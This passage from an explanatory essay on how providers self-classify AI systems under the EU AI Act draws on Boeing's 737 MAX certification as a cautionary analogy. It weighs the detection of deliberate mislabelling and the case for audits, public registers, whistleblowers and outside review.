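The US aviation regulator, the FAA, had delegated much of the safety review to Boeing employees. According to a 2019 *Seattle Times* investigation, the safety analysis Boeing submitted still gave the limit as 0.6 degrees. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. Under the certification rules, a "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out a design that could fail because of a single faulty sensor.

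Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, after false sensor readings activated MCAS, and 346 people died. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived an FAA group about the extension of MCAS to low speeds. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him. The settlement came to $2.5 billion, about a tenth of which was a criminal penalty. Boeing's direct losses from the crisis were around $20 billion.

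The loss *L* in the formula above was enormous, yet it did not prevent the error. Large losses deter people who know that a label is wrong, but have much less effect on engineers who believe it is right. The workplace assistant carries a similar risk each time someone gives it more authority, and the safeguard is weaker because nobody investigates an ordinary shortlist the way investigators examine every fatal air crash.

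### Telling dishonesty from honest uncertainty

Whether a provider mislabelled a system deliberately or by mistake matters legally, because one of the two grounds for a fine under Article 80 is mislabelling a system to avoid the rules. A provider that made an honest mistake and corrects it by the deadline does not face a fine on either ground.

The provider's written assessment is the best place to start. An honest provider would normally have written it before release, considered the arguments against the exemption and described how customers actually use the product. The provider might also have taken a doubtful case to an authority or the Commission's help desk, as the European Commission's draft invites providers to do. A provider looks less honest if its sales team promotes automatic shortlisting while its file describes "administrative support", or if it keeps the label after customers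 report that they use the scores to reject people.

If nearly every classification mistake across many companies lowers the provider's costs, incentives are probably affecting how providers resolve their doubts, since confusion alone would also lead some to label harmless systems high-risk. That would not prove that any one provider lied, because people often find the convenient reading of an unclear rule persuasive.

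Clearer examples in the final guidelines should help providers that are unsure how to classify their systems, but they will have little effect on providers that already know the correct classification. For those providers, the size of *p* matters more.

### The case for self-classification

Self-classification saves officials' time and avoids delays, and any replacement would have to match these advantages. If 20,000 products came close enough to the Annex III list to need a decision, and an official spent five days on each, the work would take 100,000 working days. That is about 450 people working for a year, more than three times the AI Office's staff in late 2025. Waiting for these decisions would also delay harmless products and safety repairs.

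Providers usually know more about their software than an official could learn in five days. They have the design documents and test results, and can reconsider its risk label the day they change the product. Officials would also make mistakes. If they labelled a CV translator high-risk out of caution, its provider might spend €40,000 without making anyone safer.

The argument from expertise is weaker when a system's classification depends on how it is used. The provider knows how its scoring software works, but the employer knows whether recruiters read the CVs of people with low scores. The argument from scale justifies letting providers classify their systems first, but not leaving those classifications unchecked afterwards.

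### Audits, registers, whistleblowers and outside review

Random audits raise *p* directly. If an authority audits a share *a* of systems and each audit detects a wrong label with probability *d*, then *p* is *a* × *d*. If audits catch 80% of wrong labels, the authority would have to audit 5% of systems to reach the 4% in the earlier example, or 250 of the 5,000 exempted systems in the register. At ten person-days per audit, a team of about a dozen could do them in a year.

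The quality of the audits matters as much as their number. The New York City department found one case, while state auditors found 17. If the state's figure is right, the department's *d* was about 6%, and it would have needed to examine two-thirds of all companies to reach a *p* of 4%.

Random selection would also let authorities estimate how often labels are wrong, a figure that is currently missing. If 12 of 100 randomly chosen systems had the wrong label, the true rate would probably lie between 7% and 20%. Complaints cannot provide this estimate, because they come mostly from people who already suspect a problem. The Act allows authorities to make appropriate checks using the database, but a full evaluation under Article 80 requires sufficient reason to doubt the label, so a random programme would probably have to begin by asking providers for their written assessments.

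Public registers make this kind of sampling possible and let competitors, journalists and researchers look for odd entries. A vendor that spent €40,000 on compliance has a good reason to report a rival's similar product that claims the exemption. But the EU register will contain only high-risk systems and those whose providers claim the exemption. To find products missing from the register, an authority would have to sample from other sources, such as advertisements for HR software or public purchasing records.

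Whistleblowers can provide evidence of what a company knew, which an audit often cannot. In the Boeing case, internal messages from 2016 about the change to MCAS became public only in October 2019, after both crashes. EU law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and the Commission opened an online channel for such reports in November 2025. Whistleblowing helps most when a developer is dishonest about its system's classification, because employees who sincerely believe the classification is right have nothing to report.

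Outside review before release would catch both honest and dishonest errors, but it costs more and takes longer. Of the systems listed in Annex III, the Act provides for outside certification only for biometric ones, such as face recognition. Extending full certification to every listed system would require many more qualified reviewers. The provider would also normally choose and pay the reviewer, so it could look for a lenient one.

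A review of the label alone would cost much less than a review of the whole system, but it would have to come before the provider's decision. In New York, an independent auditor examines the software only after the employer has decided that the law applies, so an employer that wrongly decides it doesn't apply never hires one. An EU authority could avoid this by requiring a short outside opinion whenever a provider advertises a product for recruitment, lending or another field on the list without labelling it high-risk. Such a rule would need a change in the law, and it would still miss the workplace assistant as long as its provider advertised it only for writing letters.
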